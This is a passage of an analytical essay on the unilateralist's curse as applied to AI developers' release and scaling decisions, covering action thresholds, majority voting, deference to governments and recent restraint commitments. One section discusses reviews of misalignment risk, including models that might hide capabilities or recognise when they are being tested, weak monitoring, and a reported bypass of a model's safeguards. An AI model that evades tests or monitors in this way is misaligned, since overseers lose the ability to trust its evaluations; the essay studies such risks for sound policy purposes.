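The calculation also works in reverse when a joint pause needs all five companies, so that any one of them can spoil it by refusing. Each company should assume that the other four are willing to join, and should refuse only if its own estimate of the pause's value is below −1.13. The chance that a pause worth +1 fails because someone refuses then drops from 57.8% to 8.0%.

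### Do rational actors escape the curse?

These figures support the argument that the curse affects only naive actors, but how much rationality helps depends on the kind of evidence the actors have.

Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer published a less encouraging analysis in 1998. It concerned juries that must be unanimous to convict, but the same mathematics applies here because an initiative goes ahead unless everyone holds back. Suppose a release is equally likely to be good or bad, and each of five companies runs a single pass-or-fail test that is right 75% of the time. If every company with a pass went ahead, a company that was alone in going ahead would have the only pass against four fails, so going ahead would be a mistake. If no company ever went ahead, a company with a pass would learn nothing from the others' restraint and would have good reason to go ahead.

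The stable policy lies between these extremes and is partly random. A company with a fail holds back, and a company with a pass goes ahead with a probability of about 0.43. The group then carries out a bad release 43% of the time, compared with 76% for naive companies and 25% for a single company. It also misses a good release 14% of the time. As more companies join, the rate of bad releases settles at about 42%. Rational actors therefore avoid the near certainty of a mistake that large naive groups face, but they do not always eliminate the unilateralist's curse.

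They do worse here because a pass is always equally strong evidence. In the bell-curve model, an actor can wait for an unusually high estimate, which is much more common when the initiative is good. A company that sees only a pass or a fail can't do this. Developers that want to reason from the decisive case should therefore record whether a model passed a test, how far it was from failing, and how much they trust the test. Talking to each other would help even more, since a majority vote among the five companies would be wrong only about 10% of the time.

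Armstrong accepts that actors should lower their estimates when any one of them can act alone, and raise them when any one of them can block action. But he questions whether society needs individuals to reason this well. Markets, courts, politics and academia often produce good results from people's biases. Most entrepreneurs pursue ideas that other people think are worthless, and most of them are wrong, but it is still good that they try. The curse may give an entrepreneur good reason to expect failure, but not to stop. International treaty negotiations, though mainly meant to coordinate action, also make governments share information and estimates.

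This is a good reason not to apply the threshold to every new product, but a weaker one where nobody can correct a mistake later. Armstrong himself argues that large technology companies should take the curse into account, because a harmful but popular innovation that reaches many people at once may be impossible to regulate away. He adds that they may still go ahead, as long as they do not rely on their first, naive judgment. He thinks smaller companies have less need to worry, because regulators are more likely to be able to withdraw their products afterwards. That distinction does not hold for model weights, since regulators cannot recall published weights, whatever the size of the company that released them.

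### Whether people reason this way

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can apply the full method. Even unbiased people only approximate rational calculators, and the value of a real initiative rarely comes as a single number that actors can compare. The formula also requires every actor to know the prior, the size of the errors and how many others could act, and to trust that the others use the same rule.

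The auction studies give these doubts mixed support, since bidders in experiments failed to correct for the winner's curse but firms in real auctions did much better. An experiment on juries is closer to the unilateralist situation because each member's vote matters only when it decides the outcome. Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey reported in 2000 that when a verdict had to be unanimous, many people voted against their own evidence, roughly as the theory of rational voting predicts. The theory predicted the groups' decisions less well.

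People seem to have particular trouble learning from hypothetical events. In a voting experiment published in 2014, Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa found that 50% to 80% of participants chose badly when they had to imagine what the others' votes would mean. This hypothetical thinking was the main difficulty, since participants learned more readily from events that had actually happened. Experience and hints did not remove the problem.

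Companies have advantages over laboratory volunteers because they can employ people who know the theory, take weeks over a decision and write down their reasoning. But the evidence suggests that a developer should not rely on its leaders' intuition to make this correction, and should replace imagined opinions with real ones whenever it can.

### A procedure for a release decision

A developer could turn the theory into a procedure that several people complete before a release.

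The developer would begin by recording its own estimate before hearing what anyone outside the company thinks. Several staff members would each write down the value they expect from the release, the main harms they foresee and how wrong they might be. They would do this separately, because the first opinion voiced in a meeting tends to influence the rest. The differences between their answers would give a rough minimum for the size of a typical error. The typical error is probably larger, since colleagues share many assumptions.

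Next the developer would list everyone who could take the same step. For a release, this means companies that have a comparable model or will have one soon enough for the timing to matter. The list should include quiet and foreign competitors, because the threshold rises with the number of actors, from 0.54 with two to 1.13 with five. It should leave out companies that only talk about such a model.

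The developer would then suppose that every company on the list had studied the same release and decided against it. Staff would write down the most likely explanations. The other companies may have discovered a danger or may expect less benefit for the public, and either is evidence about V. Or they may fear a lawsuit, lack customers for the product or earn more by keeping the model to themselves, and none of these is much evidence about V. Asking for explanations also makes the decisive case easier to imagine than asking for a probability.

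Finally, the developer would set its threshold and compare it with the recorded estimate. The exact threshold depends on assumptions that nobody can verify, but a rough rule holds when they change. For five developers with independent errors, the threshold is a little more than one typical error. If errors are twice as large as in the basic model, it rises from 1.13 to about 2.2, and if they are half as large, it falls to about 0.58. A developer with an estimate of 0.7 should therefore hold back in the basic model. If all five tested their models well enough to halve their errors, and its estimate stayed the same, it could go ahead. Better testing lets developers make more of the good releases without making more of the bad ones.

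If the developer later learns what a rival actually thinks, it should revise its estimate using that opinion instead of the imagined one. If it adopts a rival's pessimistic estimate, it should not also raise its threshold because that rival held back, since that would count the same evidence twice.

Commercial interest biases the first step by inflating the company's own estimate, and the third by leading staff to look for harmless explanations of their rivals' restraint. Someone whose pay doesn't depend on the release could do both steps independently. The developer still acts on its own revised estimate under this procedure, whereas under one form of the moral norm of restraint it imagines a vote and obeys the result.

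### Why restraint is harder to interpret in a scaling decision

The procedure assumes that the others could have gone ahead and chose not to. This is often reasonable for a release. If four companies have comparable models and for several months none has offered the public a certain capability, their restraint probably reflects some judgment about it, though perhaps a commercial one. Publishing weights is a partial exception, because a company that sells access to its models has a financial reason to keep the weights private even if it thinks publishing them would benefit the world.

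A company that has not started a larger training run may lack the chips, electricity, money or research results it needs. Its inaction is then no evidence about V, and a developer that treated it as caution would be deferring to a judgment the company never made. If only one of four rivals could carry out such a run, the group has two members instead of five, and the threshold falls from 1.13 to 0.54.

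Secrecy makes the problem worse. Rivals can see a public release but may not learn of a training run for months, so a company that believes it alone is willing to train a larger model may be the third to have started. Or it may be the first to face the choice, and the others may intend to follow as soon as they can. Their restraint becomes more informative only once they have been able to act for some time.

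When deciding whether to scale a model, a developer therefore learns more from the opinions others have expressed than from their conduct. An outside evaluator that has studied the developer's evidence can provide such an opinion, even though it could not train the model itself.

### How METR's review could change Anthropic's estimate

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the danger from misaligned models, meaning models whose aims differ from those their developer intended. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

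Anthropic supports the rating with a chain of claims. Its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Undetected severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. If misalignment appears only in some situations, the expected harm is low, and safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe. The report also lists ways this could be wrong. For example, models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, or might recognise tests more often than it thinks.

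Three METR researchers reviewed the argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They relied much less on Anthropic's alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

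If Anthropic gave METR's conclusion the same weight as its own, its estimate would not change, because both put the risk in the same category, but giving METR's reasons equal weight would change it a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe requires a model capable of causing one, misalignment and a failure of the safeguards. The company puts their chances at 2%, 20% and 20% and treats them as independent, so its overall estimate is 0.08%. A reviewer accepts the 2% but thinks that neither alignment training nor safeguards can be counted on at all, so its upper estimate is 2%. Both might call the risk "low", but the midpoint of their estimates is about 1%, 13 times the company's figure.

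The difference becomes much larger for the next model. If there is a 50% chance that it will be capable of causing a catastrophe, Anthropic's reasoning gives a risk of 2%, METR's upper estimate is 50% and the midpoint is 26%. The 50% figure exaggerates METR's position, since METR did not say that alignment training and safeguards were worthless. If Anthropic gave weight to METR's view, it could still reasonably continue to use the models that METR reviewed. But it would have much less reason to assume that a more capable model would also be safe, and it would need better evidence of alignment and stronger monitoring before deciding whether to scale.

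METR's agreement is also weaker confirmation than it may appear. The researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. If the report omitted something important, both parties would have missed it. METR's criticism is more informative because the researchers found weaknesses in evidence that Anthropic had selected. Anthropic could veto the review or remove parts of it, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

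In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra explains why outsiders have trouble checking such judgments. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish the results of alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra argues that safety standards cannot develop if everyone must rely on opaque judgment. For a company that practises deference, the difficulty of checking means larger errors and therefore a higher threshold.

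METR had made similar criticisms before. In October 2025, it reviewed an Anthropic report and agreed that the risk was low, citing experience with earlier models and their limited capabilities, but disputed part of the alignment argument. In March, METR (2026) warned that the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 might be less reliable because the model could tell when it was being tested. A company that takes its peers seriously should notice when the same reviewer keeps accepting its conclusion for a reason that will weaken as its models improve.

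A second case from the same autumn concerned the danger of AI speeding up its own development. METR had much more access to Anthropic's private data for this assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Deference on that point could change a decision even though both sides agreed about the overall risk. An early warning is useful only if it comes in time, so a company that considered its reviewer a peer would begin at least some of the planned precautions while the question remained open.

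Other developers can learn less than Anthropic can from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to METR, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could speed up its rivals. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and a rival can give them some weight without seeing the evidence, which is an advantage of deference over full deliberation. But METR also notes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a rival cannot tell whether it would have chosen the same one as METR.

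## Restraint as a moral norm

Under a moral norm of restraint, a developer keeps its own estimate of a release but follows a group rule on whether to act on it. In the opening example, the fifth company may still believe that its four rivals are wrong, and may say so in public, but it holds back because under the rule the decision belongs to the group. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". They offer this norm for cases where actors can't remove the curse by talking or by adjusting their beliefs.

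### Obeying without agreeing

A norm about conduct is easier to monitor than epistemic deference, because rivals can see whether a company released a model but not whether it sincerely lowered its estimate. Executives who have spent months on a model may also find it easier to wait than to stop believing in it.

Independent opinions also help the group. If five companies vote on a release worth −1 and their errors are independent, they wrongly approve it 3.1% of the time. If half the variance of their errors is common to all of them, they wrongly approve it about 11% of the time. A company that adopts the prevailing opinion before it votes adds little to the result. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay that attacks the principle of conformity, worries that people who fear the curse will also discourage dissenting opinions, and suggests that they "think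 unilaterally, act multilaterally".

Bostrom and colleagues call this form "moral deference", but other philosophers use that phrase for something else. Covaci (2019), in *Against Moral Deference*, defines it as adopting a judgement as one's own solely because of the expertise of the person who gives it. In a standard example, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat. A trustworthy friend tells her that it is wrong, and she accepts this without further thought. Covaci argues that repeatedly deferring like this is bad to some extent, because it replaces a person's own practical deliberation and so keeps them from exercising and developing their ability to deliberate.

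This criticism mostly does not apply to the norm of restraint. A company that loses a vote need not think the winners are wiser, and it had to deliberate before voting. But the criticism partly applies to a company that always waits for others to decide. A developer that expects a government to approve or reject every model may stop assessing its models carefully, and the group would then lose one of its independent judgments.

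### The tallest decides

Bostrom and colleagues begin with a deliberately silly rule. The tallest person able to undertake an initiative goes ahead if they think its value is above zero, and everyone else holds back. For companies, alphabetical order would work as well as height. Under this rule, with five actors, an initiative worth −1 goes ahead 15.9% of the time and one worth +1 goes ahead 84.1% of the time, the same rates as with one actor.

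The rule removes the curse without improving anyone's judgment, because the group makes one decision instead of five. It also needs no discussion, as long as everyone knows who decides. A similar rule would work for a joint pause. If one company decided for all five whether to join, a pause worth +1 would fail 15.9% of the time instead of 57.8%.

But nothing corrects the decider's errors, including any bias from the prospect of profit. Bostrom and colleagues also think such a rule is very unlikely to be widely accepted. No developer would let a rival control its products just because of the rival's name. A decider chosen for its competence, such as a well-staffed public authority, would be easier to accept and more accurate.

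### Deferring to laws and customs

Under the next rule, actors should defer to existing institutions, such as laws or customs, if universal deference to them would lift the curse. A custom that leaves each company to decide for itself doesn't meet this condition, because the curse would remain even if everyone followed the custom.

In the early 2000s two studies, one on a modified mousepox virus and one on making poliovirus from chemicals, raised fears that published research could help people build biological weapons. A group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for this risk and to seek outside advice before publishing them. The procedures had no legal force, but Bostrom and colleagues think they may have helped to lift the unilateralist's curse.

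For an AI developer, this rule means accepting a government's release process even when the developer thinks it is too cautious. Suppose an authority decides for all five companies, and its estimates vary as much as a company's but are half a unit too low on average. It would approve 69.1% of releases worth +1, so a developer could rightly complain that it blocks some good models. But it would approve only 6.7% of releases worth −1, while five naive companies deciding for themselves would carry out 57.8% of them. Excessive caution is therefore not by itself a sufficient reason to defy the authority.

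### The American release process

The United States began to build such a process on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directed agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". It also directed them to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence.

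Early access lets government officials form their own estimate, but it doesn't remove the unilateralist's curse by itself. If each developer still makes the final decision, the most optimistic one can go ahead. Deference would require every developer to treat the government's answer as final.

Ten days after the government ordered Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5, which was already public, the two sides disagreed about the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, sets out both accounts. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, a trusted partner (reportedly Amazon) had demonstrated a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic refused the government's request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. The Commerce Department then used export controls to order the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart,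 Mythos 5. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It could not reliably check users' nationality in that time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was obeying the order but disagreed with it. It had seen the technique find only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all frontier developers.

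This is a weak test of a moral norm, though, because Anthropic was obeying a legal order. The norm would have mattered earlier, when by Sacks's account the government had only made a request. Whether Anthropic should have agreed to that request depends partly on whether the government would have asked the same of other companies. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable cyber capabilities. If an authority stops one of five naive companies, there is still a 49.9% chance that at least one of the other four makes a release worth −1. Restricting a single company therefore does little to lift the curse, although it may be justified if only that company's safeguards have failed.

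OpenAI came closer to following the norm two weeks later. It had planned to open its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI said publicly that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports the company's objection that the process kept its best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step towards wider availability while it worked with officials on a repeatable process. The administration reportedly cleared a broad launch on 8 July, so complying delayed OpenAI by about twelve days.

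OpenAI may have complied out of fear rather than principle. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the company had certainly noticed what happened to Anthropic and that the framework is voluntary in name only. The think tank wants Congress to replace the framework with clear rules and let courts review any restriction.

Bostrom and colleagues warn that deference to institutions may sometimes mean deferring to biased procedures or agents. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the American process for testing AI models is biased, because the government has kept it secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that officials finished the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing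 Framework* adds that the administration later declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reports that the big companies have read the rules in a preview that largely left out open-source developers. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) describes a further concern, that staff of a supposedly independent testing centre in the Commerce Department now report informally to a White House office.

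Conner, who also wrote the think tank's analysis, points out in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that even the range of models the framework covers is unclear. A developer can't judge whether universal deference would lift the curse if it doesn't know what the rules are or whom they cover. Anthropic says that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. These conditions are sensible, but a company could use them to reject any process that went against it. A developer can guard against this by asking whether it would have accepted the same process if the decision had gone against a rival.

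### When governments disagree

National laws alone cannot prevent the unilateralist's curse if a model can cross borders. Bostrom and colleagues point out that where no international law applies, deferring to national laws creates a new unilateralist situation between nations. The nation with the most favorable view of the initiative is the most likely to allow it.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. It does not require approval before release, but the European Commission can require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. A developer that defers to the Act would complete a serious risk assessment before it sold a model in Europe, and would withdraw the model if the Commission told it to, even if it thought the Commission was wrong.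 It could still sell the model elsewhere.

Letting each government decide separately is tolerable for a controlled service, since each keeps some power over how people use it on its own territory. It doesn't work for published weights, because people everywhere can download them once one country permits their publication. Five governments that judge such a release separately are as prone to the unilateralist's curse as five companies.

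If a developer obeyed the strictest government everywhere, each decision would rest on the most pessimistic judgment. With five governments, a release worth +1 would go ahead only 42.2% of the time. It might be better to publish weights only if most of the governments with relevant expertise would allow it. No institution currently provides that answer, so the developer would have to estimate it. The American framework and the European Act also mainly address models that a company intends to offer to others, so they give a developer much less to defer to when it decides whether to start a larger training run.

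### Holding a vote

Where existing institutions fail, actors can create their own procedure. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975, which produced broad agreement on guidelines for resuming the work.

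The microbiologists proceeded by consensus, but Bostrom and colleagues also propose a rule for actors who can't reach consensus. Each should promote a majority vote among those capable of undertaking the initiative, defer to the result and encourage the others to do the same. If five actors vote on their own estimates, a majority approves 3.1% of initiatives worth −1 and 96.9% of those worth +1.

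Majority voting works well because the middle estimate decides, so one extreme estimate has little influence. If the prospect of profit adds a full unit to one company's estimate, a majority wrongly approves the release 6.8% of the time, compared with 74.9% when all five act alone. Voting protects less against a bias that everyone shares. If a release looks half a unit better to all five than it is, a majority wrongly approves it 17.5% of the time.

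Voting is less accurate than pooling evidence because it ignores the size of each company's estimate. If three companies estimate the value of a release at 0.2 and two estimate it at −2, a majority votes for it, although the average estimate is −0.68.

A real vote needs a question, an electorate and a date, and a badly chosen question could spoil it. If companies vote on whether one of them may release its model, its rivals gain customers by voting no. They should instead vote on whether any of them may offer a given capability to the public, in a specified form and with specified safeguards, so that a company voting no also gives up its own chance to offer it.

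The question should also offer only two options, because majority preferences can form a cycle when there are three. Suppose one company prefers a full release, then a limited one, then none. Another prefers a limited release, then none, then a full one. The third prefers no release, but ranks a limited release below a full one because it thinks a limited release gives a few customers too much power. Two of the three then prefer full to limited, two prefer limited to none, and two prefer none to full, so whoever set the order of the votes could determine the result.

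The vote should be late enough for companies to study the evidence, but before anyone has announced a launch. A refusal needs an expiry date, after which the companies vote again. Otherwise, a decision made on early evidence could become a permanent ban. A vote on scaling must come before the training run starts, when companies have only forecasts to go on. If the voters are competitors, a promise to obey the result may also count as an illegal agreement to restrict output.

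### Who should have a vote

One clear advantage of limiting the vote to actors capable of the initiative is that they are often easy to identify. But Bostrom and colleagues give several reasons why this may be the wrong electorate.

The moral argument for conformity is that other people have to live with the result. Suppose two of the three actors able to carry out an initiative favour it, but it would affect millions of people, almost all of whom think it harmful. It seems wrong for two votes to settle the matter. There is also an argument that everyone competent to judge the initiative should have a vote, even if they could not carry it out, because this would make the judgement more accurate.

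A subtler problem is that the capable actors may have become capable only because they liked the idea. Suppose ten companies consider building a dangerous capability worth −1, and only those with a positive estimate go on to build it. The chance that at least one does is 82.2%. If the builders then vote among themselves without reconsidering, they will always approve the release. If all ten voted, a majority would approve it only about 0.2% of the time. Limiting the vote to builders leaves out the useful opinions of the companies that decided against building.

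But outsiders may lack information they need to vote. In their 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues return to the scientists who know how to make HIV spread through the air. The public can't vote on whether to publish the method without learning it, which would amount to publishing it. The scientists could instead imagine that outsiders knew the method, and ask whether those outsiders would vote to release it in the actual world, where it is still secret. A developer whose model finds serious flaws in widely used software could reason the same way, and could also brief a small outside panel in confidence.

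Bostrom and colleagues also give a reason to make the electorate smaller. Suppose five nations could each cool the planet, and four agree to obey a vote. The fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. The four give up some freedom to act alone, so it seems unfair to let the fifth influence them without doing the same. Excluding it may also encourage nations to commit to obeying the vote, though it doesn't stop the fifth from acting. The four remaining voters may tie. If a tie counts as a refusal, they approve an initiative worth −1 in 1.4% of cases, but approve one worth +1 in only 87.9%.

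Bostrom and colleagues leave the dispute open. For AI releases, the case for a wider electorate seems strong, because the companies share a commercial interest in going ahead. If four equally competent outsiders without that interest joined five companies with half a unit of bias, the chance of wrongly approving a release worth −1 would fall from 17.5% to 4.0%. The outsiders would have to promise confidentiality, and the companies should not be able to pick only sympathetic ones.

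### Imagining the vote

An actor that can't arrange a vote can try to predict the result. Under this rule, it goes ahead if and only if it judges that a majority of the capable actors would vote in favour. No actor has to contact another or promise anything. If every prediction were correct, the results would match those of a real vote.

The predictions must rest on more than the actor's own opinion. Suppose, as in the calculation of the action threshold, that an initiative is as likely to be good as bad before anyone studies it. An actor with a positive estimate and no other information should expect the others to have positive estimates too, since its own estimate is evidence about the value they are all trying to judge. It will therefore predict a majority in favour and go ahead. If all five actors reason this way, they behave exactly like naive actors, so the rule does not reduce the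 curse.

Better information helps, but mistaken forecasts can bring the curse back. Suppose most companies oppose a release, and each of the five independently has a 90% chance of predicting this correctly. The chance that at least one gets it wrong and goes ahead is 41%. If each has a 98% chance of being right, that risk falls to 9.6%. Bostrom and colleagues expect actors to overestimate how far others share their views, though they think the rule would still help if the most optimistic actors realised they were unusually optimistic. A cautious developer should therefore go ahead only if it predicts a clear majority in favour.

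To make an honest forecast, a developer could ask staff outside the product team to predict each rival's vote and give reasons, before anyone sets a launch date or starts a training run. The staff could draw on the rivals' published safety policies, public statements and earlier releases. Comparing the forecast with what the rivals later said or did would show whether the staff tend to expect too much agreement. The method suits releases better than scaling decisions, since a rival's view of a secret training run is hard to predict.

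An imagined vote can give a different answer from the decisive-case reasoning used in epistemic deference. Suppose a developer estimates the value of a release at 3, far above the threshold of 1.13 for five actors, but has good evidence that most of its rivals would vote against it. If it reasons only from the decisive case, it may go ahead. If it follows the norm, it must hold back, even if it remains convinced that the release is worthwhile. If its estimate is instead 0.5 and it has strong evidence that most rivals are in favour, it must hold back under decisive-case reasoning but may go ahead under the norm.

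The table compares the rules when all five actors follow them, with independent errors and no bias.

| Rule | Goes ahead, V = −1 | Goes ahead, V = +1 | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 57.8% | over 99.9% | Nothing |
| The tallest decides | 15.9% | 84.1% | Knowing who decides |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 96.9% | An organised vote that everyone obeys |
| Imagined vote, perfect forecasts | 3.1% | 96.9% | Full knowledge of the others' views |
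| Imagined vote, based only on one's own estimate | 57.8% | over 99.9% | Nothing |
| Action threshold | 8.0% | 94.9% | Knowing the number of actors and the size of their errors |
| Pooling all evidence | 1.3% | 98.7% | Full and honest sharing |

The table has no row for deference to institutions because its results depend on the institution. Bostrom and colleagues expect the best norm to combine several rules, depending on which laws exist and how easily the actors can communicate. A developer might obey a sound public process where there is one, seek a vote where there isn't, and imagine a vote if the other actors refuse to hold one.

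### Why different moral theories can accept such rules

A developer does not need to settle which moral theory is true before it adopts one of these rules. According to rule consequentialism, an act is right or wrong depending on whether it follows the rules whose general acceptance would have the best expected consequences. Bostrom and colleagues think these rules plausibly include a norm of restraint, because premature action by optimists does a lot of harm and most people can't do the calculations that would correct for it. For a rule consequentialist, breaking that norm would be wrong in itself.

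Other theories can treat the norm as a guideline. Many people accept that an actor has moral reason to undertake an initiative only if it would contribute to the common good. Because of the unilateralist's curse, actors who apply this principle directly will often fail to satisfy it, so they may do better by following a rule about votes or institutions.

In their 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of legal authority. For Raz, the normal way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the other person would comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following the first person's directives than by relying on their own judgment. This account also suggests that a developer has reason to obey a government that judges releases better than developers acting separately do, but much less reason to obey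 one that uses the process to punish its critics.

The two views of the norm can lead to different decisions when a developer feels certain that the vote was wrong and that its model would save lives. A rule consequentialist would say that the developer must still hold back, unless the best rules include an exception for such cases. Someone who treats the norm as a guideline could allow a release if the developer really did know better. But the most optimistic member of a group is likely to feel certain whether or not it is right. An exception would need evidence that the other voters had not seen, and in most cases the developer could show it to them and ask for another vote.

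### The objection from history

The most vivid example of the historical objection is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that showed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought that a leak would not serve the common good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them, he would have kept silent. In 2013 Bostrom and colleagues also admitted that the principle could be seen to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church and stopped promoting the theory that the earth orbits the sun. They called such implications embarrassing for their argument.

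*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes the objection further. Bostrom and colleagues suggested that the curse may once have been useful because other forces held people back, and the essay argues that those forces still operate. People copy the majority and stay loyal to their friends, and groups punish dissenters with prison, lawsuits, or the loss of funding and promotion. Above all, better ways of doing things are hard to find. A principle of conformity would therefore slow progress in most fields. The essay holds that where caution is necessary, as with weapons technology, people already understand the dangers, and well-meaning individuals cause little of the harm. It concludes that anyone who wants to stop an action should argue from its specific harms.

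One reply is that the Ellsberg example uses the wrong electorate. The American public and opponents of the war had a stake in the papers, and many of them might have voted for the leak. The same reply applies to two of the essay's other heroes, Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis. An electorate that included the victims would have been very different from the authorities Tubman and Schindler defied.

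Another reply, which appears only in the 2013 version, is that unilateral action may have been unwise but lucky, as when a gambler wins a bad bet. Winning thousands of separate bad bets would be strange, but past innovations may have amounted to one large bet that science would turn out well, in which case its success is not very surprising. This reply weakens the objection without refuting it, because a single successful bet is also poor evidence that the gamblers were foolish.

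The basic model helps to show which rules the objection threatens. Suppose every initiative is worth either −1 or +1. Five actors do better acting alone than obeying a majority vote only if good initiatives outnumber bad ones by about 18 to 1. The required ratio falls to about 2.6 to 1 if the alternative is obeying a single unbiased decider, and to about 1.1 to 1 if the decider's estimates instead run a full unit too low. Galileo defied an authority much more like this overcautious decider than a fair vote among astronomers. History is therefore stronger evidence against automatic deference to institutions than against voting.

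The objection applies less to a company that releases a product than to a lone dissident, who risks prison or the loss of a career. The pressures the essay describes do restrain some companies, as the June order against Anthropic shows, but the revenue and investment that a popular model brings push strongly the other way. The essay's claim that people already understand the dangers also fits AI poorly. Anthropic and the government examined the same method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and one saw a few minor flaws where the other saw something close to a working cyberweapon. They disagreed even though both were arguing about a specific harm, as the essay recommends.

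Several of the essay's examples also involve actions unlike a release. Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, proposed something a hospital could test on its own wards and abandon if it failed. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. He is famous for refusing to help start something irreversible, so the closest parallel at an AI company is an engineer who refuses to approve a release.

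Ellsberg's own parallel is an employee who reveals that a company has hidden evidence of danger. A norm of restraint among developers gives that employee no reason to keep quiet, since the people at risk would probably vote to be told.

A developer that wants to publish its weights while its rivals keep theirs closed has a better claim to the dissident tradition. Its rivals profit from selling access, and open-source developers had little part in the preview of the American framework, so neither a vote among the leading companies nor deference to that framework would be a fair way to judge its case. It could reasonably ask for an electorate that includes independent researchers and users. But it should ask that electorate before it publishes, because it can't take the weights back if a refusal turns out to be right.

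## The restraint that AI developers have promised and practised

AI developers made several promises of restraint in 2025 and 2026. None of the promises below binds a company to obey a vote of its peers, but some resemble other parts of the principle of conformity. The table sorts them by whether they depend on what rivals do, apply regardless, or were made jointly by several companies.

| Kind | Promise or statement | Decision | Closest form of the principle | What would break it |
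|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on rivals | Anthropic will follow stricter standards if it is confident that other developers do | Release and scaling | Moral norm of restraint, but any one company can spoil it | Ignoring the standards after the others have met them |
| Depends on rivals | OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without them | Release | None, since careful companies follow a careless one | Relaxing them without meeting OpenAI's own four conditions |
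| Holds regardless | OpenAI writes a safety case before each major training run | Scaling | Collective deliberation, if it shares the safety case in time | Starting such a run without one |
| Holds regardless | Anthropic delays training its next model until January | Scaling | Epistemic deference in effect, through a higher action threshold | Starting earlier |
| Holds regardless | Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models | Release | The same | Offering one to the public before safeguards improve |
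| Holds regardless | Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research | Scaling | The same | Using it sooner |
| Shared | Employees ask for tools to slow AI development | Scaling | Moral norm of restraint, as a request for a group procedure | Nothing, since the signatories promise nothing |
| Shared | Six companies accept four layers of control and regular meetings | Release and scaling | Collective deliberation, through the meetings | Leaving out a layer or abandoning the meetings |

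### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks used to commit the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. A new version dropped that commitment in February 2026. According to PC Gamer, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, explained the change to *Time* by saying that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

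Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version of 8 July) lists two sets of measures for each dangerous capability. The first is what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals. The second is what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

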